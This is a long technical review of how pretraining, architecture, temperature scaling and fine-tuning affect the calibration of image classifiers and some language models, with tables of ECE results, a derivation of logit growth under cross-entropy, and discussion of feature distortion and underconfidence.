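Temperature scaling separated several model families that had overlapped on a plot of ECE against error because each had its own average overconfidence or underconfidence. After scaling, larger models in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. At any given accuracy, ViTs had a lower ECE than BiT networks, which had a lower ECE than SimCLR models. Changing a BiT network's size or pretraining set did not give it the ViTs' combination of accuracy and calibration.

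Model size and amount of pretraining apparently did not explain the differences in calibration, so Minderer and colleagues pointed to architecture as a major influence. The two best-calibrated families were ViT and MLP-Mixer, the latter of which uses neither convolution nor attention. The researchers speculated that the assumptions built into convolution might hurt calibration.

This argument works by elimination, so it depends on having considered all the plausible alternatives. Model families also differ in data augmentation, regularisation, optimiser and fine-tuning schedule. The experiment varied pretraining data only for BiT, so a transformer might have responded differently.

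Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, disputed the belief that transformers are intrinsically more reliable. In some cases, convolutional networks with similar pretraining and fine-tuning were about as robust as transformers to changes in the images. Pinto and colleagues suggested studying how pretraining, fine-tuning and architecture interact, instead of looking for a special property of transformers.

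A year later they tested calibration too. By then there was a better convolutional network to test: ConvNeXt, which borrows much of its design and training recipe from transformers but has no attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, took ready-made models from a public library, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They tested each one twice, first with the same image preparation for every model (shrink the picture, then cut out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels) and then with the preparation that the library recommends for that model. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the picture. All figures are percentages, without temperature scaling:

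| Model | Type | Accuracy, same preparation | ECE, same preparation | Accuracy, recommended preparation | ECE, recommended preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0 | 3.5 | 80.1 | 1.6 |
| BiT-R101x1 | Convolutional | 75.9 | 5.1 | 82.0 | 1.2 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2 | 9.4 | 84.5 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 86.3 | 2.3 | 86.3 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0 | 1.4 | 77.9 | 1.4 |
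| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4 | 1.8 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7 | 8.4 | 84.8 | 8.5 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 85.8 | 5.5 | 86.0 | 5.7 |

Attention alone doesn't make a classifier well calibrated, since the transformers include some of the best and some of the worst calibrated models. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are both transformers pretrained on the same dataset, but their ECEs differ by 7 points, far more than those of ViT-L/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-L.

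Image preparation matters about as much as anything else in the table. When all models use the same preparation, BiT-R101x1 is much worse calibrated than either ViT. With its recommended preparation, and no retraining, it has the lowest ECE in the table and is 4 points more accurate than ViT-B/16. Much of the clear advantage that ViTs have over ResNets under shared preparation is therefore an artefact.

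These results don't quite refute the 2021 claim, because they leave out temperature scaling. Swin-B is probably underconfident. On ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, it makes far more mistakes but its ECE drops to about 2%, which is hard to explain if it was overconfident to begin with. A single temperature might correct most of this underconfidence, and the transformers might then be similarly calibrated again. Pinto and colleagues do refute the idea that one can count on a downloaded transformer to be well calibrated because it is a transformer.

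### How unequal pretraining can look like an architecture effect

Pinto and colleagues also criticise how earlier studies chose their models. One study compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Another cut a transformer's training from 300 epochs to 100 to match a ResNet, which left the transformer far below its usual performance. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) makes the similar criticism that ViTs are usually trained with more advanced recipes. It compares ConvNeXt with a ViT trained with an improved recipe, and uses two CLIP models trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs.

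How badly can an unequal comparison mislead? Pinto and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining, which gives a good idea. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes. The figures are again percentages:

| Model and pretraining | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-R | ECE, ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet only | 3.3 | 8.2 | 22.8 | 38.3 |
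| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k first | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.9 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet only | 5.1 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 32.6 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-21k first | 8.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 45.4 |

On ImageNet-R, the transformer Swin-B has an ECE of 2.1% and ConvNeXt-B has 2.6% when both are pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Without that pretraining, the ECEs are 8.7% and 8.2%. Comparing the pretrained Swin-B with the ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet would therefore show a fourfold difference in ECE, nearly all of it due to pretraining rather than architecture.

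On ordinary ImageNet images, the extra pretraining slightly improved ConvNeXt-B's ECE but worsened Swin-B's from 5.1% to 8.5%, so the same unfair comparison would make the convolutional network look better. The effect of pretraining on calibration thus depends on the network, which supports the 2021 suggestion to study the interaction and shows the limits of testing BiT alone.

Differences in the amount of pretraining data are less likely to explain the calibration ranking that Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet, because BiT ranked between SimCLR and ViT with all three pretraining sets. Differences in training recipes could still explain it. Ruling that out would require comparing a ConvNeXt and a ViT with matched pretraining and fine-tuning, after temperature scaling.

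Extra pretraining data seems to affect calibration more on sketches than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the table, it changed ECE on ordinary pictures by at most 3.5 points, in either direction, but cut ECE on sketches by about 14 points for ConvNeXt-B and 15 for Swin-B. Most of the cut on sketches came from better accuracy. If the networks are overconfident at every confidence level, which is plausible on sketches, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. Higher accuracy then accounts for 10.4 points of ConvNeXt-B's cut and 12.8 points of Swin-B's, and lower confidence accounts for the remaining 3.5 and 2.5 points or so.

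### One hundred models under distribution shift

The BiT experiment measured ECE only on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so it could not have detected an effect like this. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) looked for one in tasks other than ImageNet in a much larger study, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters on five datasets, each with images from several sources, or domains. Four of the datasets contain everyday objects and scenes. PACS, for example, has paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of seven classes. The fifth contains tissue images from five hospitals. For each dataset, they held out one domain, fine-tuned on the others, and measured accuracy and ECE on the held-out domain.

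Every model trained for 5,000 steps of 32 images each, so longer fine-tuning cannot explain why one model ended up better calibrated than another. However, 5,000 steps is at least 16 passes over the training images of PACS but well under one pass over those of DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in all.

Larger models had lower ECE on the unseen domain. On PACS, each doubling of the parameter count lowered ECE by roughly the same amount. VGG networks and MLP-Mixers did not follow the general trend. Minderer and colleagues had already seen something similar on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean pictures, but their calibration worsened less as the corruption became severe.

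More pretraining data also lowered ECE. Naganuma and colleagues compared ConvNeXts and ViTs of the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet and on versions of it with roughly ten times as many images. The models pretrained on more data tended to be more accurate and better calibrated on the unseen domain. These were ready-made models, so the ones pretrained on more data may also have been pretrained for longer.

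Here too, better accuracy probably accounts for much of the improvement. On OfficeHome, which contains images of 65 kinds of everyday objects, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ConvNeXt-B raised accuracy by about 3 points on the familiar domains but by about 17 points on the unseen one. The study reports ECE only for the unseen domains, so it doesn't show whether more pretraining data also improves calibration on familiar ones.

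#### Pretraining methods and exceptions

For ViTs of the same size, supervised pretraining gave higher accuracy and lower ECE on unseen domains than DINO or MAE, two methods that learn from images without labels. This fits the earlier result for SimCLR. Still, the ViT that Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned after label-free pretraining was better calibrated than the same network trained from scratch.

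High ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict good accuracy or calibration on unseen domains. EfficientNets, which were designed by an automated search for high validation accuracy, were less accurate and less well calibrated on unseen domains than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. Newer training recipes raised the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 by up to 5 points, but ResNets pretrained with them were often less accurate on the unseen domains than the originals, and not consistently better calibrated. Naganuma and colleagues interpret both cases as overfitting to ImageNet. For the ResNets, they suspect the loss function or the optimiser, but the recipes change too many things at once to identify the cause.

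CLIP was another exception, with ECE rising as its image network grew. This is weak evidence against the general trend because it comes from three models, two ResNets and a ViT, none of them fine-tuned.

### Good calibration on one task says little about the next

If some architectures were inherently better calibrated than others, they should keep that advantage when fine-tuned for a new task. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* with 11 transformers, including a ViT, a Swin and several less common designs. Starting from ImageNet weights, they fine-tuned each one for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16×16-pixel images, then ranked the transformers by ECE on each dataset.

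The ranking on the reduced ImageNet was largely unrelated to the ranking on either CIFAR dataset. The study compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. With only 11 models, unrelated rankings typically give values within about 0.23 of zero by chance, so a moderate relation could go unnoticed.

The same study has much stronger evidence from convolutional networks, though these were not pretrained. Tao and colleagues trained 6,466 small designs for 200 epochs each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet. ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with ECE on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets' images are the same size and come from the same source. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, ECE on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with ECE on the reduced ImageNet.

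Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated families on ImageNet were also the best-calibrated on ImageNet-R and other changed versions. They changed only the test pictures and kept each classifier the same, whereas every network in the benchmark was trained again on new classes. A classifier's relative standing may therefore survive a change of pictures but not another round of training. A model's published ECE on ImageNet is of little use to someone who is about to fine-tune it.

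Temperature scaling also changes how models rank by calibration error. Tao and colleagues found almost no relation between ECE before and after it, for both the transformers and the convolutional networks, so two studies can rank the same models differently if only one applies temperature scaling.

### Why both findings can be true

In the BiT experiment, more pretraining data did not improve calibration. In the direct comparisons, however, pretrained networks were usually better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. These results come from different situations, so they do not necessarily conflict.

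BiT's smallest pretraining set was ImageNet, which was also the target task, so the network in the first row of that table never saw images from anywhere else. In effect, it was trained from scratch on the target task in two stages, so the experiment also compares pretraining with training from scratch. The R50x1 had an ECE of 1.85% both with no outside images and with 300 million, so pretraining on the 300 million did not improve its calibration.

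The size of the target dataset probably explains much of the difference. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from a simple inequality:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left| \text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} \right|$$

This is always true. What they add are two observations about networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. ECE on the training images was close to zero for every architecture they tried. And the difference between test and training ECE was never larger than the difference between test and training error. Together these give a rough limit:

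$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \lesssim \text{Error}_{\text{test}} - \text{Error}_{\text{train}}$$

They illustrate this with a small ViT trained to tell cars from trucks. With only 10,000 training images, the network had a test ECE below 5% early in training, while it still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later it memorised the training images, and its test ECE rose almost to its test error, which means its confidence was nearly 100% even when it was wrong. When the network instead trained on new images in every epoch, it could not memorise them, and its ECE stayed low.

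CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A network trained on it from scratch for long enough classifies nearly all of them correctly, so the upper limit on its ECE is close to its test error, perhaps 25%. Pretraining lowers this limit by reducing test error, and short fine-tuning lowers it further by leaving less time for memorising. ImageNet has more than a million training images, which are harder to memorise, so a network trained on ImageNet alone already has a smaller gap between training and test error, and pretraining on other images can reduce it less.

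This explanation is likely but unproven. Carrell and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and observed the limit in experiments without proving that it must hold. The limit is also only an upper bound, so ECE can be low even when the limit is high. A direct test would be to fine-tune the three BiT versions on shrinking portions of ImageNet and see whether those with more pretraining data become better calibrated than the others.

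Temperature scaling explains another part of the conflict. The BiT figures were measured after temperature scaling, while the largest advantages of pretraining seen on CIFAR were measured before it. On CIFAR-100, a simple correction removed nearly all of the fine-tuned ViT's advantage in ECE. Temperature scaling can't explain the whole conflict, though, because the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on BiT before scaling either.

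The effect of extra pretraining on calibration also depends on distribution shift. If a network has already been trained on a million ImageNet photographs, more pretraining improves its calibration little on similar photographs. On sketches, the same extra pretraining can cut its ECE by more than half, as it did for ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B.

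## How fine-tuning makes a classifier overconfident

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning, so researchers can compare its calibration before and after on the same task. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tests this with a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet for 10 epochs. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.5% and ECE from 5.7% to 8.8%. On five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, average accuracy barely changed, from 58.4% to 57.5%, but ECE rose from 7.4% to 21.9%.

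The network made about as many mistakes on the shifted images after fine-tuning as before it, so the change in calibration must come from its confidence. The original network had an ECE of 7.4%, so its mean confidence was at most 66%. If the fine-tuned network is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is about 79%. Explanations for such a rise usually start with the cross-entropy loss.

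### Why training enlarges the logits

Write the logits for an image as $z_k = s\,u_k$, where the scores $u_k$ are fixed and $s$ is a positive scale. Raising $s$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature: the predicted class stays the same and confidence goes up. If $y$ is the true class, the cross-entropy loss for the image is

$$\ell(s) = -\log p_y = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s u_j} - s\,u_y$$

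and its derivative in $s$ is

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k u_k - u_y.$$

The sum is the expected score under the classifier's probabilities, so the derivative is this expected score minus the score of the true class.

If the classifier gets the image right, $u_y$ is the highest score. An average of the scores is below the highest one unless they are all equal, so the derivative is negative for every $s$. Once the classifier gets every training image right, increasing $s$ therefore always lowers the training loss, which approaches zero as $s$ grows without limit.

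On an image that the classifier gets wrong, a large $s$ puts nearly all the probability on the wrong class. The expected score then approaches that class's score, which is higher than $u_y$, so the derivative becomes positive. As $s$ increases further, the loss on this image grows roughly in proportion to $s$, while the possible reductions in loss on the other images shrink to zero. Even one mistake in the test set therefore makes the best $s$ for that set finite.

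Suppose a classifier with three classes gives every image the logits 4, 0 and 0 in some order, and training then doubles them. The first row below shows the logit scale with the lowest loss on a test set where 90% of the predictions are right. The middle row shows the classifier before the doubling, and the last row shows it afterward.

| Logits | Confidence | Loss on a right prediction | Loss on a wrong prediction | Mean loss at 90% accuracy |
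|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.89, 0, 0) | 0.900 | 0.105 | 3.00 | 0.394 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 | 0.036 | 4.04 | 0.436 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 8.00 | 0.801 |

If the classifier labels every training image correctly, doubling its logits cuts the training loss from 0.036 to 0.0007. On the test images, this leaves the predicted classes unchanged, but it nearly doubles the loss and raises confidence from 6.5 to 9.9 percentage points above accuracy. The test loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, at 90%.

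The logits grow more slowly as they get larger. If $s = 1$ corresponds to (4, 0, 0), the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ on a correct prediction is −0.14 at $s = 1$ and −0.003 at $s = 2$. If gradient descent changed only $s$, in very small steps, going from (4, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0) would take about 48 times as long as going from (0, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0). A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate may therefore end before the logits have grown much. Logits in real networks can grow faster, because several layers contribute to the scale and common optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients.

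#### Scale in real networks

In a real network the scores and the scale change together. The final layer computes each class's logit by multiplying the network's features (its internal description of the image) by a vector of weights for that class. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) derives the same tendency for these weights. Once each class's vector points towards the features of its own examples and away from those of other classes' examples, making the vector longer lowers the loss.

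Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to easy images. Under cross-entropy, these images keep increasing the logits even after the network classifies them with high confidence. When networks trained with cross-entropy started to become miscalibrated, the size of their weights rose sharply.

The overall size of the logits is still an unreliable guide to confidence. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, point out that adding the same number to every logit can make the logit vector longer without changing the probabilities. The logits (14, 10, 10) give the same confidence as (4, 0, 0). Confidence depends on how far apart the logits are, which they measure by the range, the highest logit minus the lowest.

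Researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet with 16 pictures per class, using several methods that leave most of the network frozen, and tested it on four shifted versions of ImageNet. Where adaptation worsened calibration, the norm of the logit vector had fallen, but the range between the largest and smallest logits had grown. They then rescaled the adapted network's logits for each image to the range that the original CLIP gives for the same image. For CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ViT-B/16 from 6.6% to 4.9%, close to the original CLIP's 4.8%. For another method, TaskRes, ECE fell only from 7.5% to 6.2%. Since the rescaling cannot change a prediction, this is fairly direct evidence that logits spread too far apart cause part of the overconfidence in lightly adapted image classifiers. Full fine-tuning changes far more weights, so the result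 may not extend to it.

### The gap between training and test accuracy

Training adjusts the scale to reduce the loss on the training images. In the three-class example, the loss is always lowest when confidence equals accuracy. The best scale for a network that gets 92% of its training images right therefore gives a confidence of 92%, but if the network gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as the scale grows. Confidence thus tends to follow training accuracy. If confidence is similar on test images, overconfidence is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy. With a test accuracy of 90%, that is 2 points for a network with 92% training accuracy and 10 points for one with 100%. Networks are often somewhat less confident on images they have not trained on, which would make this difference an upper limit.

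Carrell and colleagues found this limit in their experiments, and their small ViT for cars and trucks fits the derivation well. Its test ECE started to rise while its test error was still falling, when the model already gave most of its predictions a confidence of 0.9 or more. By the end, its test ECE was close to its test error, just as the gap in the example above approaches the 10% error rate as the logits grow.

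In another experiment, eight networks were trained for 100 epochs on between 500 and 10,000 images. The networks with more test errors at the end of training had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), and the relationship was almost linear. Experiments with ten classes and 25,000 training images showed a similar pattern.

*What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that if a two-class classifier behaves similarly on training and test data, in a strong statistical sense, its binned calibration error is also similar on both. A classifier that has memorised its training images does not meet this condition.

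#### Fine-tuning can narrow or widen the gap

Carrell and colleagues used neither pretraining nor data augmentation, so applying their limit to fine-tuned networks is an inference, though a natural one. Good pretrained features raise test accuracy, which brings it closer to training accuracy. But a large pretrained network can memorise a small target dataset, and then its training accuracy reaches 100% regardless of its test accuracy.

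Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*. They adapted CLIP's ResNet-50 to sketches from DomainNet, using only about 20,000 training images. The linear probe had a test accuracy of 89.1% and an RMS calibration error of 3.6%. Full fine-tuning reached high accuracy on the training images but only 76.1% on the test images, and its RMS calibration error was 16.3%. On CIFAR-10, with a different pretrained ResNet-50, full fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe (95.4% against 91.4%) and slightly better calibrated (3.3% against 4.1%).

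Both results are expected from the gap between training and test accuracy, but a proper test of the limit would need training and test ECE for the same fine-tuned networks at several points in training. The third dataset, Living-17 (17 groups of animals), fits less well. The probe and the fine-tuned network both reached 95.2% accuracy, but their RMS calibration errors were 6.9% and 11.3%. A network that is wrong on 4.8% of images cannot be overconfident by more than 4.8 points on average, so the 11.3% must come from underconfidence or from very large gaps in a few bins.

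Fine-tuning can make a network overconfident even while its performance on new images is improving. *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Lifespan Prediction from Images* (2025) describes a vision transformer with over a billion parameters that estimates how many years a person has left to live. During fine-tuning, the network overfitted its training images, yet its loss on test images fell with every epoch. It still became overconfident, because it learned to estimate its certainty from the training images, on which it was more accurate than on new ones. The task is regression, but classifiers can become overconfident for the same reason. The researchers could have trained the certainty estimates on separate images, but that would have meant removing images from a training set that already had few for some ranges of remaining lifespan. Fine-tuning had reduced the mean error by only 0.1 to 0.2 years,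 so they kept the pretrained network frozen instead.

### A random final layer distorts the features

Fine-tuning on new classes normally starts by replacing the pretrained network's final layer with a randomly initialized one. The first predictions are therefore little better than guesses. The gradients that reach the earlier layers pass through these random weights, so the earlier layers start adapting to a final layer that has not yet learned to classify.

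*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes fine-tuning in a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. In a smaller version, the network computes $v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ make up the pretrained feature layer and $v$ is the new final layer. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the features are perfect and only $v$ has to be learned. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is zero.

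A linear probe finds $v = 2$ and is right for every input, including those where $x_2$ is not zero. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together but cannot change $b_2$, because $x_2$ never affects the training loss. With very small steps, it ends at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training examples perfectly, but it multiplies $x_2$ by 1.25 instead of 2. Training has changed the features only in the direction that the training data cover, and the final layer suits only the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that in their linear setting, with good pretrained features, full fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe at every point in training when the test data differ enough from the training data, so stopping early does not solve the problem.

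If fine-tuning starts from $v = 2$ instead, the loss is already zero and nothing moves. This suggests training the final layer first, as a linear probe, and only then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tried it on image classifiers with six training sets and ten shifted test sets. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Ordinary test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
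| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Final layer first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

They also measured how much fine-tuning distorted the features. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images slightly farther than those of shifted images (0.0188 against 0.0167). When the final layer was trained first, both moved less than a tenth as far. Even when they used the shifted test images to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy on these sets, against 67.1% for the linear probe.

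There is good evidence from image classifiers that distortion occurs and lowers accuracy under distribution shift. Its link to overconfidence is an inference: the training images determine the scale of the logits, distortion causes extra mistakes on unfamiliar images, and nothing in the loss lowers the confidence on those images to match. This cannot fully explain the overconfidence of the ViT-B/16 in Oh and colleagues' experiment. The model's accuracy on the shifted sets fell by less than a point, so extra mistakes explain very little of the 14.5-point rise in ECE.

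### What training the final layer first does to confidence

If distortion were a main cause of overconfidence, training the final layer first should improve calibration too. The table compares this order with ordinary full fine-tuning on six combinations of network and dataset. The first three rows give ECE from Oh and colleagues, and the last three give RMS calibration error from Trivedi and colleagues, all in percent. MoCo pretrains a network on unlabelled images.

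| Network and target images | Ordinary images, full fine-tuning | Ordinary images, final layer first | Shifted images, full fine-tuning | Shifted images, final layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 8.8 | 5.1 | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 9.9 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 25.2 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.8 | 10.4 | 28.0 | 32.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, DomainNet sketches | 16.3 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 11.0 |
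| MoCo ResNet-50, Living-17 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| MoCo ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

Training the final layer first lowered calibration error in three of the six cases on ordinary images, and in only two on shifted images. The large improvement on DomainNet came with a large gain in accuracy, from 76% to 90% on ordinary images and from 45% to 80% on shifted ones. On Living-17, accuracy on shifted images also rose, from 72% to 83%, but calibration on them got worse. The three CLIP networks trained on ImageNet are perhaps the clearest evidence of inconsistency, because the effect changes direction from one network to the next even though the data and the researchers are the same. This order of training is therefore an unreliable way to avoid overconfidence, though it can improve accuracy.

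Tomihari and Sato offer a possible reason, based on experiments in which they trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 13 classification datasets. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, training only the final layer increased the size of its weights from 0.8 to 31, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 0.8. When these weights are large, small changes in the features are enough to change the logits, so the features stay closer to their pretrained state. But large weights can also spread the logits farther apart and raise confidence, which may harm calibration.

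Their calibration results only partly support this argument. With full fine-tuning, ECE on RTE was almost the same whether or not the final layer was trained first (21.7% and 21.2%). With LoRA the difference was larger, at 18.1% with the final layer trained first and 11.9% without. Temperature scaling brought all four figures down to between 5% and 6.2%, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits. The size of the weights probably overstates the effect on confidence, because RoBERTa's pretrained features are almost parallel for different sentences and the final layer needs large weights just to tell them apart.

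*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), a study of the calibration of foundation models, trains the new layers first and then the whole network, and chooses the length of each phase based on accuracy. Its results therefore do not isolate the effect of the order. It would help to measure both weight size and ECE in image classifiers trained with and without the first phase.

### Following one network through fine-tuning

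Most studies measure calibration only at the end of fine-tuning. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, measured it after every epoch. They adapted CLIP to Stanford Cars, photographs of 196 car models, with MaPLe, a prompt-tuning method that adds trainable vectors to both the image and the text part of the network. They used only some of the classes for training, with a few pictures each. At every epoch they recorded accuracy, ECE and how far the logits had moved from those of the original CLIP:

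$$d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| z_k - z_k^{\text{original}} \right|$$

In the first epochs, accuracy rose quickly, $d$ stayed small and ECE fell. Accuracy on the training classes then levelled off while $d$ kept growing, and ECE reached its minimum and began to rise. Late in training, $d$ and ECE both increased markedly, although accuracy on these classes was nearly constant. On the classes left out of training, ECE also rose and accuracy eventually fell. The network was therefore best calibrated some time before training ended, at a point that could not be identified from accuracy.

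As the derivation predicts, changes in the logits improve the network's predictions while it still has much to learn, and later changes that lower the training loss mainly affect its confidence. The VGG-16 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 went through a similar sequence, but over hundreds of epochs.

Lv and colleagues call this evidence illustrative and not causal, with good reason. They plotted ECE and not mean confidence, so the curves do not show whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram from a late failure shows strong overconfidence, but another of their diagrams shows an underconfident network. The distance $d$ does not indicate direction either, because it grows whether the logits spread apart, move closer together, or all shift by the same amount.

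To see whether the pattern was more general, they calculated the mutual information between $d$ and ECE during training for five prompt-tuning methods on four datasets. Mutual information is zero if two quantities are unrelated and higher the more knowing one helps predict the other. It was positive in all 20 cases, ranging from 0.34 to 0.89. However, two quantities that both drift as training proceeds will show such a relation even if neither affects the other, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

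Averaged over 11 datasets, MaPLe's ECE at the end of training was only 2.8% on the classes it had trained on. Prompt tuning changes few weights, so also recording mean confidence and the range of the logits at each epoch of full fine-tuning would be more informative about the networks that end up badly overconfident.

#### Examples the network already gets right

A language-model experiment suggests that the point where accuracy levels off depends on what the network learned in pretraining. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) divided multiple-choice science questions into those Llama3-8B could already answer and those it could not, then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets with different proportions of each. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the set contained only unknown questions, but with only known questions, accuracy stopped rising after about 200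 steps while confidence kept climbing. Even a set with one known question in five gave worse calibration than a set with none.

This is expected from the loss, because an example that the network already classifies correctly can hardly improve accuracy but still increases the scale. If the same holds for images, a long training run that starts from good pretrained features would mostly raise confidence, because the network classifies most of its training images correctly within a few epochs. The benefit of pretraining for calibration would then depend on stopping soon enough, as Hendrycks and colleagues did after ten epochs. For image classifiers this is still an inference. Even for language models, leaving out the known examples does not reliably help, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

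### Does fine-tuning erase good calibration?

Logit growth also happens in networks trained from scratch. Another explanation, which applies only to pretrained networks, is that pretraining on varied data produces features that let a network respond with suitable uncertainty to many kinds of input, and fine-tuning on a narrow task overwrites those features. Researchers call this forgetting.

The clearest account of how fine-tuning causes overconfidence concerns language models. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) first tested RoBERTa on its pretraining task, guessing hidden words. Its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% on seven collections of text, and rose only a little when they hid half of the words instead of 15%. They then fine-tuned the network to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. Throughout training,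 its confidence increased on questions from the same source, on sentence pairs from Twitter, and on Wikipedia text unrelated to the task. Confidence was highest on the Wikipedia text, reaching nearly 100% after three epochs. The pretrained features had separated texts from different sources, but fine-tuning made these texts hard to distinguish. Methods that keep the network closer to its pretrained state gave better calibration, especially on unfamiliar text.

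One weakness in this argument is that RoBERTa had no calibration on the new task to forget, since it was well calibrated at guessing words, not at comparing questions. It may instead have lost the ability to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. CLIP allows a cleaner comparison because the original and fine-tuned networks do the same task. Oh and colleagues measured a tripling of ECE on shifted images, which looks like this kind of forgetting, but logit growth alone could produce the same figures.

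Temperature scaling can help distinguish the two explanations. If fine-tuning has only enlarged all the logits, one temperature should correct the overconfidence on both ordinary and shifted images, whereas if the network can no longer tell the two kinds of image apart, a temperature that suits one will be wrong for the other. He et al. report that temperature scaling cannot correct the near-certainty on unrelated text, which supports the forgetting explanation for language models.

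The evidence so far for image classifiers fits both explanations. Murugesan and colleagues restored the original range of the logits using a separate factor for each image, taken from the original CLIP. This corrects a general enlargement of the logits, but it also restores any information the original network captured about unfamiliar images. Repeating the experiment with a single factor for all images would show how much of the improvement depends on that information.

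## Why some transferred models are underconfident

Fine-tuning can also leave a network's confidence well below its accuracy. Researchers have documented this in classifiers fine-tuned on all of ImageNet and in classifiers adapted to new classes with as few as one image per class. The two cases probably have different causes.

### Underconfident ImageNet classifiers

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Achim Hekler, Lukas Kuhn and Florian Buettner tested six ready-made ImageNet classifiers. They call three current-generation models: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. All three were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, and the pretraining of BEiT and EVA, which are transformers, included filling in hidden parts of pictures. The other three models were older: ResNet-50, Swin and ViT-B/16. Of these, only the ViT had any training beyond the target task.

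ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 9.4%, while the ViT reached 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. Reliability diagrams showed that the current-generation models were underconfident. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence is about 77%, 9.4 points below its accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was general underconfidence that a single temperature could correct.

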